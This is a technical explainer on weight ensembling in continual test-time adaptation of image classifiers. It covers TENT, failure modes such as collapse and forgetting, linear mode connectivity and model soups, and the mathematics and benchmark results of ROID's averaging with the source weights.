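# Weight ensembling in continually adapting neural networks: what it stabilises and where it fails

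## What goes wrong when a deployed network keeps adapting itself?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples, and the weights usually stay fixed after that. In test-time adaptation, the network keeps updating its weights after deployment, using the unlabelled data it is classifying. This can recover much of the accuracy that a network loses in unfamiliar conditions, but over a long run it can also leave the network worse than if it had never adapted. One remedy is weight ensembling, which repeatedly averages the adapting weights with another set of weights.

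Deployed networks adapt because the data they meet in use can differ from their training data, which is called distribution shift. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassifies 23.9% of the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2023) reports an error of 82.0% for the same network on photographs of the same classes with heavy noise, blur, fog and similar damage.

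The damaged photographs come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet's validation images and introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It has 15 types of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), each at five severities. Many imitate the effects of physical causes, such as low light (Gaussian noise), a moving camera (motion blur) and ice on the lens (frost). CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C apply the same corruptions to small images in 10 and 100 classes. Work on adaptation mostly uses severity five, the worst. A domain is a stretch of data with one set of conditions, such as fog. The source network is the network as it was before deployment, and its weights are the source weights, θ₀.

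### How TENT adapts a network

In test-time adaptation, data arrive as a stream of batches, often of 64 images. The network predicts on a batch, computes a loss that needs no labels, and updates its weights to lower that loss before the next batch arrives. It has no access to its training data, which the owner may be unable to share or store.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed the method that much later work extends or uses as a baseline. TENT's loss is the entropy of the predictions. For one image, with p(ŷ_c) the probability that the network gives to class c,

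H(ŷ) = −Σ_c p(ŷ_c) log p(ŷ_c).

With two classes and natural logarithms, an even split of probability has entropy 0.69, a split of 90 to 10 has 0.33, and complete certainty has 0. Lowering the entropy therefore makes the network more confident. The justification is a correlation observed on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where predictions with lower entropy were more often right.

TENT changes only the network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network on a common scale. Each batch goes through four steps:

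1. For every channel of a normalisation layer, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch, and standardise the values: x̄ = (x − μ)/σ. An ordinary network would use a mean and deviation from its training data. TENT discards those.
2. Rescale the result to x′ = γx̄ + β and pass it on. At the end of the network come the predictions for this batch.
3. Compute the entropy of these predictions.
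4. Move γ and β (the scale and shift) one gradient step towards lower entropy, and leave all other weights alone.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. Step 4 comes after the prediction, so an update affects only the next batch.

On CIFAR10-C, the source network's error was 40.8%. Recomputing the statistics without training anything reduced it to 17.3%, and TENT reached 14.3%, so most of the gain came from recomputing the statistics. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues also tested pseudo-labelling, which treats the network's own confident predictions as correct labels; its error was 15.7%. If the pseudo-label is the network's full set of class probabilities, training on it amounts to minimising entropy, as TENT does. Both methods train the network on its own predictions, and neither loss measures whether a confident prediction is correct.

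### Four different failures

These early tests restarted from the source weights for every corruption. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) removed the restarts and ran the 15 corruptions of CIFAR100-C one after another. TENT's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last. On that last corruption, the source network and a network that only recomputed its normalisation statistics both had an error of 41.2%. TENT's gradient updates therefore caused the rise, not harder images or the recomputed statistics.

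Accounts of such declines often conflate four failures. One is error accumulation, a feedback loop in which a wrong pseudo-label produces an update that makes further wrong pseudo-labels more likely. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) reproduced it in a classifier simple enough to analyse. Two classes of points lay on a line around the values 0 and 2. After each batch, the classifier moved its estimate of each class's centre slightly towards the points it had just assigned to that class. Without interference, it stayed accurate. The researchers then flipped 10% of the correct labels for the second class in every batch. The estimated centre of the first class moved towards the second, so the classifier assigned more of the second class's points to the first, which moved the centre further, until every point was assigned to one class. Because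 the researchers introduced the errors themselves, the simulation shows that a steady one-sided error is enough to start the loop, but not how often a real network makes one. In measurements, error accumulation appears as an error rate that rises over time on data of constant difficulty.

The loop can end in collapse, which *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines as accuracy below that of the unadapted source network. This report uses that definition. Hoang and colleagues use a stricter one, under which some classes that occur in the data vanish from the predictions. The two often coincide because the loss is entropy, which is exactly zero when a network assigns every image to one class with full confidence. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recorded this under severe Gaussian noise. The predictions narrowed to a single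 class, while the size of the gradient jumped and then fell almost to zero, leaving little gradient to move the network out of that state. The same network stayed stable at severity three.

Two measurements detect collapse: a comparison with a frozen source network on the same images, and the total variation distance between the true and predicted class shares. This distance is half the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between a class's true share and its predicted share. It is 0 when the shares agree, and 0.9 when ten classes are equally common but the network only ever predicts one.

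Catastrophic forgetting is loss of accuracy on data that the network handled before it adapted. Tests on the current domain cannot detect it, so Marsden and colleagues alternated stretches of corrupted images with the full set of clean ImageNet validation images. They found that the error of CoTTA, a method by Wang, Fink and colleagues, rose on the clean images after each corruption, even though CoTTA restores a few randomly chosen weights to their source values at every step to prevent forgetting.

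The fourth failure is that adapting to one domain can make the network worse on domains it has not met yet. Marsden and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with TENT on 40,000 images of a single corruption, then measured its error on 10,000 held-out images under each of the 15 corruptions. A learning rate of 0.001 helped more than one of 0.0001 on the same corruption and on similar ones, but made the error worse on others. This loss of generalisation, as they call it, also occurred when they trained on the correct labels. Unlike error accumulation, it therefore comes from training on a narrow slice of data, and better pseudo-labels would not cure it. The experiment measures only the current weights, so other tests are needed to assess adaptability, meaning whether further updates could still repair the error.

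### Streams that can expose the failures

The simplest continual test presents the 15 corruptions in sequence at severity five, with no signal to the network when one ends. On CIFAR10-C, the sequence contains 150,000 images. ImageNet-C has a short form with 5,000 images per corruption and a long one with 50,000, often called concatenated ImageNet-C. The length matters, because in the comparison by Marsden and colleagues every method reduced the error on the short form, but only a few avoided collapse or a renewed decline in performance on the long one.

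The order of the classes also matters. In an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) stream, images within a domain arrive in random order, so each batch contains a mixture of classes. In a class-correlated stream, images of one class come in runs, as cars do on a motorway. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) generated such runs artificially for CIFAR10-C in *NOTE*. TENT's error was 18.8% on the i.i.d. stream and 76.4% on the correlated one, compared with 42.3% for the source network on both. Recomputing the statistics without any training gave 21.6% and 73.4%, so nearly all of the harm came from batch normalisation. If almost every image in a batch shows a car, the batch mean contains much of what distinguishes cars, and subtracting the mean removes it. Error also rose on real driving video with artificial rain, from 12.3% for the source network to 35.4% with recomputed statistics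 and 39.6% with TENT.

A network can thus perform worse than its source from the very first batches, before errors can accumulate. Small batches, which give poor estimates of the mean, and batches that mix several corruptions cause similar trouble. Marsden and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics gave no benefit when all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C were shuffled together. The error was 82.5%, compared with 68.6% when the corruptions came one at a time. Networks with group or layer normalisation avoid this problem because they compute the statistics within each image. They can still collapse, however, as the network that Niu and colleagues saw collapse to predicting one class used group normalisation.

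Other benchmarks repeat earlier conditions. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran a network that labels every pixel of a street scene through fog, night, rain and snow, repeating the sequence ten times. They measured mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions, where higher is better. TENT's score at night fell from 40.2% in the first round to 29.8% in the tenth, while the source network stayed at 40.3%. Hoang and colleagues had in mind a surveillance camera whose lighting repeats daily, and ran the network through the whole set of corruptions 20 times on class-correlated data. One method they tested was EATA, which skips unreliable or repetitive images and penalises movement away from the source weights. On ImageNet-C its error on the first visit was 60.4%, against 82.0% for the source network, so a test with a single pass would have recorded a success. Its error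 was 59.3% on the second visit, but had reached 84.2% by the sixth and 99.0% by the twentieth.

Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), by Press and colleagues, removes two further confounds, abrupt changes and uneven difficulty. Every image has two corruptions, and one fades in small steps as the other grows. The researchers chose the steps so that an unadapted ResNet-50 keeps roughly the same accuracy throughout: 34% on the easy streams, 17% on the medium ones and 2% on the hard ones. Any decline must therefore come from the adaptation. Each difficulty level has nine streams, one for each combination of three speeds of change and three corruption orders. Each stream has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as concatenated ImageNet-C. On the medium streams, TENT's accuracy averaged 1.4%, compared with 17.3% for the unadapted network and 27.9% for recomputed statistics alone.

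Collapse on these streams is still common. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran ten published methods on the hard streams, and six averaged less than the source network's accuracy of 1.27%. Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers, because results for the same method can differ. EATA averaged 8.7% accuracy on the hard streams in the tests of Press and colleagues but 0.82% in the rerun. Stream lengths also vary between papers, and *RDumb++* (2026) uses CCC with 1 million images per stream.

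### Stability against plasticity

A network that never changes cannot collapse or forget, but it also cannot improve on fog. Rapid adaptation lets a network fit the fog soon, but it reinforces the network's own mistakes just as quickly. This is the stability-plasticity trade-off, in which limiting bad weight updates tends to limit good ones too.

Press and colleagues measured this trade-off by running EATA with and without its penalty for moving away from the source weights. On concatenated ImageNet-C, accuracy was 43.8% without the penalty and 41.8% with it. On the medium CCC streams, which are longer, accuracy fell to 1.1% without the penalty, compared with 35.4% with it. How strong the penalty should be depends on how long the network will run and what data it will meet, neither of which its owner usually knows in advance.

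### Averaging weights, not predictions

Weight ensembling combines networks of the same architecture by averaging their parameters. An equal average of two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B is a single network with weights ½θ_A + ½θ_B, but the split can also be uneven. The adapting network can be averaged with the source network, an earlier state of itself, or another adapted copy. ROID, the method of Marsden and colleagues, mixes a little of the source network back in after every update.

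The older and more familiar kind of ensemble averages predictions. Each network processes the image separately, and the predicted class is the one with the highest average probability. Five networks therefore need five passes per image and five sets of weights in memory. A weight average needs only one pass, however many networks went into it. Averaging takes a few arithmetic operations per parameter, and the partner network's weights must be stored. When only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers change, as in TENT, the two networks share everything else, and the extra copy is less than 1% of the network's size.

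Averaging networks' weights can give quite different results from averaging their predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs a·b·x returns x both when the weights are 1 and when they are −1. Averaging the two predictions gives x, but averaging the weights makes both zero, so the resulting network returns zero for every input.

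## Why can averaging two sets of weights give a working network?

Averaging failed for the a·b·x network because very different weights can compute the same function. Large networks have an enormous number of these equivalent sets of weights, many of which differ only in the order of the hidden units, the intermediate quantities that a layer computes and passes on. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units that each multiply the input x by a weight and replace a negative result with zero, and the network outputs their sum. With weights 1 and −1, the first unit is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones, so the output is |x|. Swapping the weights doesn't change the output, but averaging the original and swapped weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

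The n hidden units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders, which is over 3.6 million for ten units. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, note that reordering the units doesn't change the network's function as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order. Nothing makes networks trained from different random starting weights arrive at the same order, so averaging them blends unrelated units. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) measured the effect on small transformers trained for one number-theory task. Each was about 99% accurate, but along the straight line between the weights of two of them, accuracy fell to 44% at the worst point, averaged over 1,225 pairs, and every pair had a large drop.

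### The loss barrier

The points on the line between two sets of weights are θ(s) = (1 − s)θ₀ + sθ₁, with s running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the greatest height of the loss L above a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses:

B = max over s of [ L(θ(s)) − (1 − s)L(θ₀) − sL(θ₁) ].

In the two-unit example, the output along the path is |1 − 2s|·|x|. The squared error at x = 1 rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0 at the end of the path, so the barrier is 1. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero.

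Even with a zero barrier, the mixture can be worse than the better endpoint. This can happen when one endpoint is much better than the other, as an adapted network usually is in fog, because the mixture only has to lie on or below the straight line between them. Computing the barrier also requires labels, so researchers can measure it on a benchmark but not during deployment.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked how much training two networks must share to be connected, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and image augmentations. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the copies' weights, and counted the copies as connected if the error rose less than 2 percentage points above the mean of the two copies'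 errors.

When the copies shared only their random initial weights (k = 0), the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits. The barrier disappeared once the copies shared the first 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the first 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Copies made later also have less time to diverge, but the barriers were the same when the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a full-length training run for every copy. The barrier therefore depends on the state from which the copies start, and a network adapted after deployment starts from fully trained weights.

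### Why the average resembles an ensemble

When two networks are close together, averaging their weights has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions. Let f(θ) be the output for one image, δ = θ₁ − θ₀ the difference between the two sets of weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives of f. Expanding f around the mixture θ(s) gives

f(θ₀) ≈ f(θ(s)) − s ∇f·δ + ½s² δᵀHδ,

f(θ₁) ≈ f(θ(s)) + (1 − s) ∇f·δ + ½(1 − s)² δᵀHδ.

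Weight the first line by 1 − s and the second by s, and add them. The gradient terms cancel, which leaves

(1 − s)f(θ₀) + s f(θ₁) − f(θ(s)) ≈ ½ s(1 − s) δᵀHδ.

The left side is the gap between the prediction ensemble and the weight average. It depends on the squared distance between the networks, how strongly the output curves along the line between them, and the mixing share s. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 for an equal average but about 0.01 when one network contributes only 1%, so a small share is much safer than an equal one.

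In the a·b·x network, averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the outputs when the two sets of weights are close. Weights of (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.9) give outputs of x and 1.08x, with a mean of 1.04x. The averaged weights, (1.1, 0.95), give 1.045x. The two networks' outputs differ by 0.08x, but the two ways of averaging differ by only 0.005x. For the distant pair (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two ways of averaging differed by as much as the output of either network.

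*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) made this argument for networks saved at successive points of one training run, and checked it on CIFAR-100. Successive networks predicted the same class for at most 87.3% of the test images, while the network with averaged weights predicted the same class as the prediction ensemble for 95.3%.

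The expansion shows only that the weight average behaves like the ensemble. Ensembles of good networks usually beat their members, but if one member has collapsed, it degrades the ensemble, and a weight average that closely matches the ensemble is degraded too.

### From Polyak averaging to model soups

Weight averaging is older than modern neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update from a small random batch, so the weights keep jittering around the minimum instead of settling there. Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992 proposed averaging the weights visited during training, which cancels most of the jitter. Polyak and Juditsky proved that this method, now often called Polyak averaging, converges as fast as any stochastic gradient method can, but their proof assumes a convex loss. With a convex loss, the loss at an average of weights never exceeds the average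 of their losses, so there are no barriers, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

Izmailov and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in a method called stochastic weight averaging. They trained a network normally for about three quarters of the usual time, then kept the learning rate high so that the weights continued to move, saved the weights after each pass through the data, and averaged them equally. On CIFAR-100, this raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy from 80.8% to 81.5% with the same total training, and to 82.2% with 50% more training. A prediction ensemble reached 82.3%.

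A more extreme run kept the learning rate fixed from the start. The individual networks were only about 65% accurate, but averaging their weights gave a network with 81.7% accuracy. According to the researchers, training with a high learning rate circles the edge of a region of good weights, and the average lies nearer the centre. Mediocre networks can therefore produce a good average if their weights lie on different sides of the same region.

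The closest earlier method to averaging with a source network is WiSE-FT. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) applied it to CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web that can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. Further training on those labels (fine-tuning) raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions, from 73.4% to 68.6%. An equal average of the weights before and after fine-tuning did better than either network on both measures, scoring 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the variants.

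Changing the learning rate, training for longer or shorter, or penalising distance from the original weights did not match this combination. Only a running average of the weights during fine-tuning did as well. Wortsman and colleagues explain part of the gain by fine-tuning only the last layer, where averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. The original CLIP was more confident than the fine-tuned network on most of the variants and less confident on ImageNet itself, so when the two disagreed, the averaged output tended to match the better network's.

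Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the method to many networks in *Model soups*. They fine-tuned one CLIP network 72 times with randomly chosen settings. The best single network reached 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and the equal average of all 72 reached 80.0%. A "greedy soup" starts from the best network and adds another only if accuracy on held-out labelled images does not fall. It kept five networks and reached 81.0%. Applied to 58 versions of a much larger network, the same procedure reached 90.94%, then the highest accuracy reported on ImageNet. A network adapting to unlabelled data cannot reject bad weights this way because it has no held-out labels.

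The soup experiments also refined the comparison with prediction ensembles. For the loss, rather than the raw output, Wortsman and colleagues derived

L_average − L_ensemble ≈ ½ s(1 − s) [ −d²L_average/ds² + β² E Var(Δf) ].

Here Δf is the difference between the two networks' outputs, Var its variance over the classes (weighted by the averaged network's probabilities), E the mean over images, and β a constant that adjusts the network's confidence. The first term favours the weight average if the loss forms a valley between the networks, because its second derivative is then positive, and favours the ensemble if the loss forms a hump. The variance term always favours the ensemble, but is small when the networks are similar or the averaged network is confident. The formula tracked the measured differences well once the researchers left out networks fine-tuned at the highest learning rate.

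### What determines whether networks stay connected

Networks trained independently can also have a low barrier between them. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reordered the hidden units of one such network to match those of another, and found no barrier between large, wide ResNets. A barrier remained between narrow networks, so differences in unit order account for only part of the problem.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much disturbance networks with shared training can withstand before a barrier forms between them. They copied a network, disturbed one copy, and trained both on identical batches. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. Pre-trained networks withstood disturbances orders of magnitude larger, but there was still a limit, and their stability varied greatly between tasks. More pre-training sometimes made language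 models less stable. The distance between two networks did not always predict the barrier. The second-order formula suggests a reason, since it includes curvature as well as distance. A method that tracks only how far the weights have moved can therefore miss a nearby barrier or react to a long but harmless move.

A low barrier between two networks does not guarantee that averaging them will bring an improvement. Two identical networks have no barrier, and their average is the same network. *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) therefore treats connectivity as necessary but not sufficient for improvement, and makes its networks differ before averaging them.

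Small mixing shares have been studied less, although they matter most when the averaging is repeated after every update. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) mixed 10% of one wide ResNet-20 into another after matching their hidden units. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without the matching it fell by 0.07 points, and moving towards random weights changed almost nothing. The gain therefore came from what the other network had learned, not from a general benefit of changing the weights slightly. Both networks had learned the same task from labelled data, so the result does not carry over directly to a source network given foggy images.

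### Are adapted networks connected?

Marsden and colleagues cite this earlier work to justify averaging with the source weights, since it suggests that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually stay in the same low-loss region. Most of the evidence for this comes from training on correct labels. Test-time adaptation has noisier targets, but it often changes only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. The other weights are then frozen, which keeps the hidden units in their original order and rules out the swap in the two-unit example. A loss barrier between the two sets of weights is still possible, because the network is nonlinear in its scales and shifts.

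Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Ensemble via Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared averaging weights with averaging outputs. They used TENT to adapt copies of one network separately to four corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity five, skipping unreliable images to prevent collapse. They then mixed pairs of copies by each method, varying the mixing proportion in steps of 0.1, and measured accuracy on all 15 corruptions. The accuracy curves for the two methods were often similar, and both kinds of mixture could be more accurate than either network alone. The curves differed more when the two corruptions were dissimilar, such as noise and blur, as expected from the second-order error.

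An equal average of all four copies gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Snow | Contrast | Mean of these four | Mean of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 9.4 | 29.1 | 15.8 | 43.9 | 24.6 | 31.8 |
| Adapted to Gaussian noise | 51.0 | 28.4 | 42.3 | 29.1 | 37.7 | 47.1 |
| Adapted to defocus blur | 12.9 | 57.2 | 38.5 | 52.5 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
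| Adapted to snow | 21.0 | 35.5 | 60.9 | 37.4 | 38.7 | 44.0 |
| Adapted to contrast | 14.0 | 43.5 | 29.0 | 67.7 | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| Average of the four weights | 30.7 | 45.7 | 49.5 | 56.0 | 45.5 | 47.6 |

The average is the best all-round network, but on each of the four corruptions it is 11 to 20 points worse than the copy adapted to that corruption. Using the matching copy for each corruption would give a mean of 59.2%. Averaging therefore loses some specialisation even when the networks are connected.

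The researchers also adapted a single network to the four corruptions in turn and averaged the weights saved after each. In three of four orders, the averaged network was more accurate on these corruptions than the final network. In the fourth (snow, contrast, noise, blur), it was slightly less accurate, with 53.1% compared with the final network's 54.6%. In the order blur, snow, contrast, noise, the final network's accuracy fell to only 0.2%. The averaged network reached 7.4%, still far below the unadapted network's 24.6%.

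These tests support connectivity between networks that have adapted successfully from the same source, but they do not measure the line from the source network to one that has been adapting for millions of images.

### When the condition breaks

High learning rates are the best-documented cause of a barrier. In the soup experiments, networks fine-tuned at a rate of 10⁻⁴ ended far from their starting weights. Barriers appeared mainly among networks trained at such high rates, and the greedy recipe often rejected these networks. Many small updates in a consistent direction can also move an adapting network far from a fixed source.

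Collapse also breaks the connection. Kim and colleagues tracked the barrier between a network adapting with TENT and a running average of its weights, on a class-correlated stream with shot noise. The barrier rose sharply as the adapting network began to collapse. Accuracy on that stream was 1.2% with TENT alone and 1.4% with the averaging and two related techniques added, compared with 6.7% for the unadapted network. Averaging can therefore stop helping when the network starts to collapse, which is when correction is most needed.

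Normalisation can make an averaged network perform badly even when the averaged weights are good. A stored mean and standard deviation describe the signals in the network that produced them, and the averaged network produces different signals. Jordan and colleagues calculated that if the values of a first-layer unit have equal variance in the two networks and correlation ρ, their variance in an equal average is (1 + ρ)/2 times the original. They typically found a correlation of about 0.4 between independently trained networks with matched units, which reduces the variance by 30%. The reduction tends to compound from layer to layer, and in a ResNet-50 the variance in the last layers fell more than tenfold. Restoring the original means and standard deviations reduced the error barrier between two such networks on ImageNet from 76% to 20%.

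Izmailov and colleagues avoid the mismatch by making one extra pass over the training data to recompute the batch statistics for the averaged weights. A deployed network can't do this because it lacks the training data. TENT's batch statistics always fit the current weights, but they are still unreliable when batches are small or class-correlated.

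## How does averaging with the source weights hold an adapting network in place?

ROID averages in small, frequent steps. After every gradient update, it replaces the current weights θ with

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀,

where α is the share of the current weights that it keeps. Marsden and colleagues fixed α at 0.99 for every dataset, so each batch mixes in 1% of the source weights. This is source averaging.

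The rule averages only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, because ROID, like TENT, freezes everything else. The scales and shifts make up 0.21% of a ResNet-50's 25 million parameters, so the stored source copy holds roughly 50,000 numbers and takes about 0.2 megabytes. A method that adapts every weight would need a full second copy, about 100 megabytes. Source averaging cannot correct the batch means and deviations when they are wrong, because the network recomputes them for each batch even with α set to zero.

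ROID's other parts shape the gradient or the final prediction. Its loss replaces entropy with a related measure, the soft likelihood ratio, whose gradient depends less on uncertain predictions. Images count for more if the network is confident about them and if their predictions differ from the recent average, which counters drift towards a few classes. A second loss term rewards similar predictions for an image and an altered copy of it. A prior correction adjusts the predictions to the mix of classes in the batch without changing the network's weights. Source averaging depends on none of these parts. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement via Domain Invariant Embedding Transformation* (2025), for instance, applies the same formula to a network that removes noise from recorded speech.

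### A fading sum of gradients

Let d = θ − θ₀ be the network's displacement from its source, g the gradient for the current batch and η the learning rate. The gradient step changes d to d − ηg. Averaging with the source, whose displacement is zero, then multiplies the result by α:

d ← α(d − ηg).

Starting from d = 0 and applying this t times gives

d_t = −η(αg_t + α²g_{t−1} + α³g_{t−2} + … + α^t g₁).

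The displacement is therefore a sum of all past gradients in which older ones count for less. With α = 0.99, a gradient's weight halves every 69 batches.

If no gradient is longer than G, the sum cannot be longer than ηG(α + α² + α³ + …), so

‖d‖ ≤ ηGα/(1 − α).

For α = 0.99, the weights can move at most 99ηG from the source weights, or 99 steps of the largest size, however long the stream is. Without averaging, this limit grows with every batch. A CCC stream of 7.5 million images has about 117,000 batches of 64, so the limit would reach about 117,000ηG by the end.

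A network reaches the limit only if its gradients keep pointing the same way. If the gradients were equally long but pointed in independent random directions, the network would typically be about 7 steps from the source weights with averaging, and 340 steps away at the end of the CCC stream without it. Error accumulation is dangerous because it can make the gradients keep pointing the same way, as the one-sided labelling errors did in the simulation by Hoang and colleagues.

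Source averaging can also move a network out of collapse when gradient descent alone can't. After a collapse to one class, the entropy gradient is almost zero, so TENT stays there. Source averaging still shrinks the network's distance from the source weights by 1% per batch. Partway back, however, the gradients return and may push the network into the same state again. Averaging also limits only the distance from the source, and weights within the 99-step limit can still perform badly.

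### The equivalent penalty

Another way to keep a network near its source is to add a penalty to the loss L, so that the network minimises L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². This is an L2 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η′ then gives

d ← (1 − η′λ)d − η′g,

while source averaging gives d ← αd − αηg. The two are identical if η′ = αη and 1 − η′λ = α, which means that

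λ = (1 − α)/(αη).

With α = 0.99 and η = 0.00025, the learning rate that TENT and ROID use on ImageNet-C, λ is about 40.

The same equivalence is well known for weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves that, under plain gradient descent, weight decay equals an L2 penalty whose strength is the decay rate divided by the learning rate. Source averaging is weight decay towards the source weights instead of zero. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) tested a penalty towards the source weights when fine-tuning on labelled data, and found it much more effective than the usual penalty towards zero. Penalising the more important weights more heavily did not improve accuracy on the new task. This is mildly encouraging for source averaging, which pulls every weight back by the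 same fraction. EATA weights its penalty by importance, and needs source images to estimate that importance.

How much adaptation the penalty prevents depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose that along one direction the loss is ½h(d − d*)², where d* is the displacement that minimises it and h is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The network settles where the pull of the loss and the pull of the penalty cancel:

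h(d − d*) + λd = 0, so d = [h/(h + λ)] d*.

The table shows how far a network moves from its source weights towards d* under plain gradient descent, for three illustrative curvatures. The batch counts, 78 and 782, match the length of one corruption in the short and long forms of ImageNet-C.

| Curvature h | 78 batches, no averaging | 78 batches, α = 0.99 | 782 batches, no averaging | 782 batches, α = 0.99 |
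|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 5% | 54% | 9% |
| 40 | 54% | 39% | 100% | 50% |
| 400 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 91% |

Averaging with the source weights keeps most of the movement in steep directions, where a small change lowers the loss a lot, and removes most of it in flat ones. In the flattest direction, averaging makes little difference during a short period in one domain, because the network would not have moved far anyway, but it has a visible effect over longer periods. Because the loss is computed without labels, directions that sharply increase the network's confidence in wrong predictions also count as steep, and averaging keeps most of the movement in them too.

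In some directions the loss curves downwards, so each step makes the next one larger. If the curvature is −h, a gradient step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηh. Averaging changes this factor to α(1 + ηh), which is below 1 only if h is less than λ. Source averaging can therefore stop a slow runaway completely, but a faster one continues until the gradients change or the displacement reaches its limit.

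### Momentum weakens the pull

These figures assume plain gradient descent, but TENT's settings for ImageNet-C, which ROID reuses, include a momentum of 0.9. The optimiser keeps a running sum v ← 0.9v + g and moves the weights by ηv instead of ηg. If the gradient stays the same, v grows to 10g, so each update moves the weights ten times as far while the averaging is unchanged. The equivalent λ falls from about 40 to about 4, and along directions with curvatures of 4, 40 and 400 the weights now settle 50%, 91% and 99% of the way to the minimum. The limit on distance rises from 99 steps to 990.

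*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes ROID's pull as a fixed penalty of 2‖θ − θ₀‖², whose gradient, 4(θ − θ₀), is almost exactly the momentum-adjusted value.

With momentum, averaging and the penalty still settle at the same weights but no longer follow the same path to them, because the penalty's gradient enters momentum's running sum and the averaging does not. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) makes the same point about ordinary weight decay, which stops being equivalent to an L2 penalty under momentum or Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical past size, including the part that comes from an L2 penalty, so the penalty has the least effect on the weights with the largest gradients. Source averaging avoids this distortion because it acts after the optimiser.

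### Earlier domains fade

The factor α also determines how long an earlier adaptation lasts. Suppose a network adapts to fog and then to snow. After 78 batches of snow, 46% of the displacement caused by fog remains (0.99⁷⁸). After 782 batches, 0.04% remains. Gradients from the snow can rebuild a change that is useful in both conditions, but source averaging does not protect a change that is useful only in fog.

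Results on a repeating stream fit this account. Lim and colleagues ran ROID 20 times through four of the hardest ImageNet-C corruptions. Accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first pass to 38.0% on the twentieth, and the mean over all 20 passes was also 38.0%, so almost all of the improvement came early. With the same architecture, a ResNet-50, an extension of ROID that also pulls the network towards averages of its earlier adapted weights reached 43.0% on the last pass. The extension also resets some layers when collapse threatens, so better retention may explain only part of the difference.

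### The sweep of α

Marsden and colleagues tested eight values of α on ImageNet-C at severity five, with the corruptions in sequence. They left out the consistency loss and the prior correction to isolate the effect of α. They used a ResNet-50 and two transformers with layer normalisation, Swin-b and ViT-b-16. The last three columns of the table below give their error rates in per cent. The half-lives depend only on α, and the values of λ assume a learning rate of 0.00025 and momentum of 0.9.

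| α | Half-life in batches | Equivalent λ | ResNet-50 | Swin-b | ViT-b-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 21 | 60.0 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 4.0 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 47.0 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| 0.9975 | 277 | 1.0 | 57.0 | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.4 | 58.4 | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| 0.9995 | 1,386 | 0.2 | 58.9 | 52.4 | 47.8 |
| 0.99975 | 2,772 | 0.1 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 47.9 |

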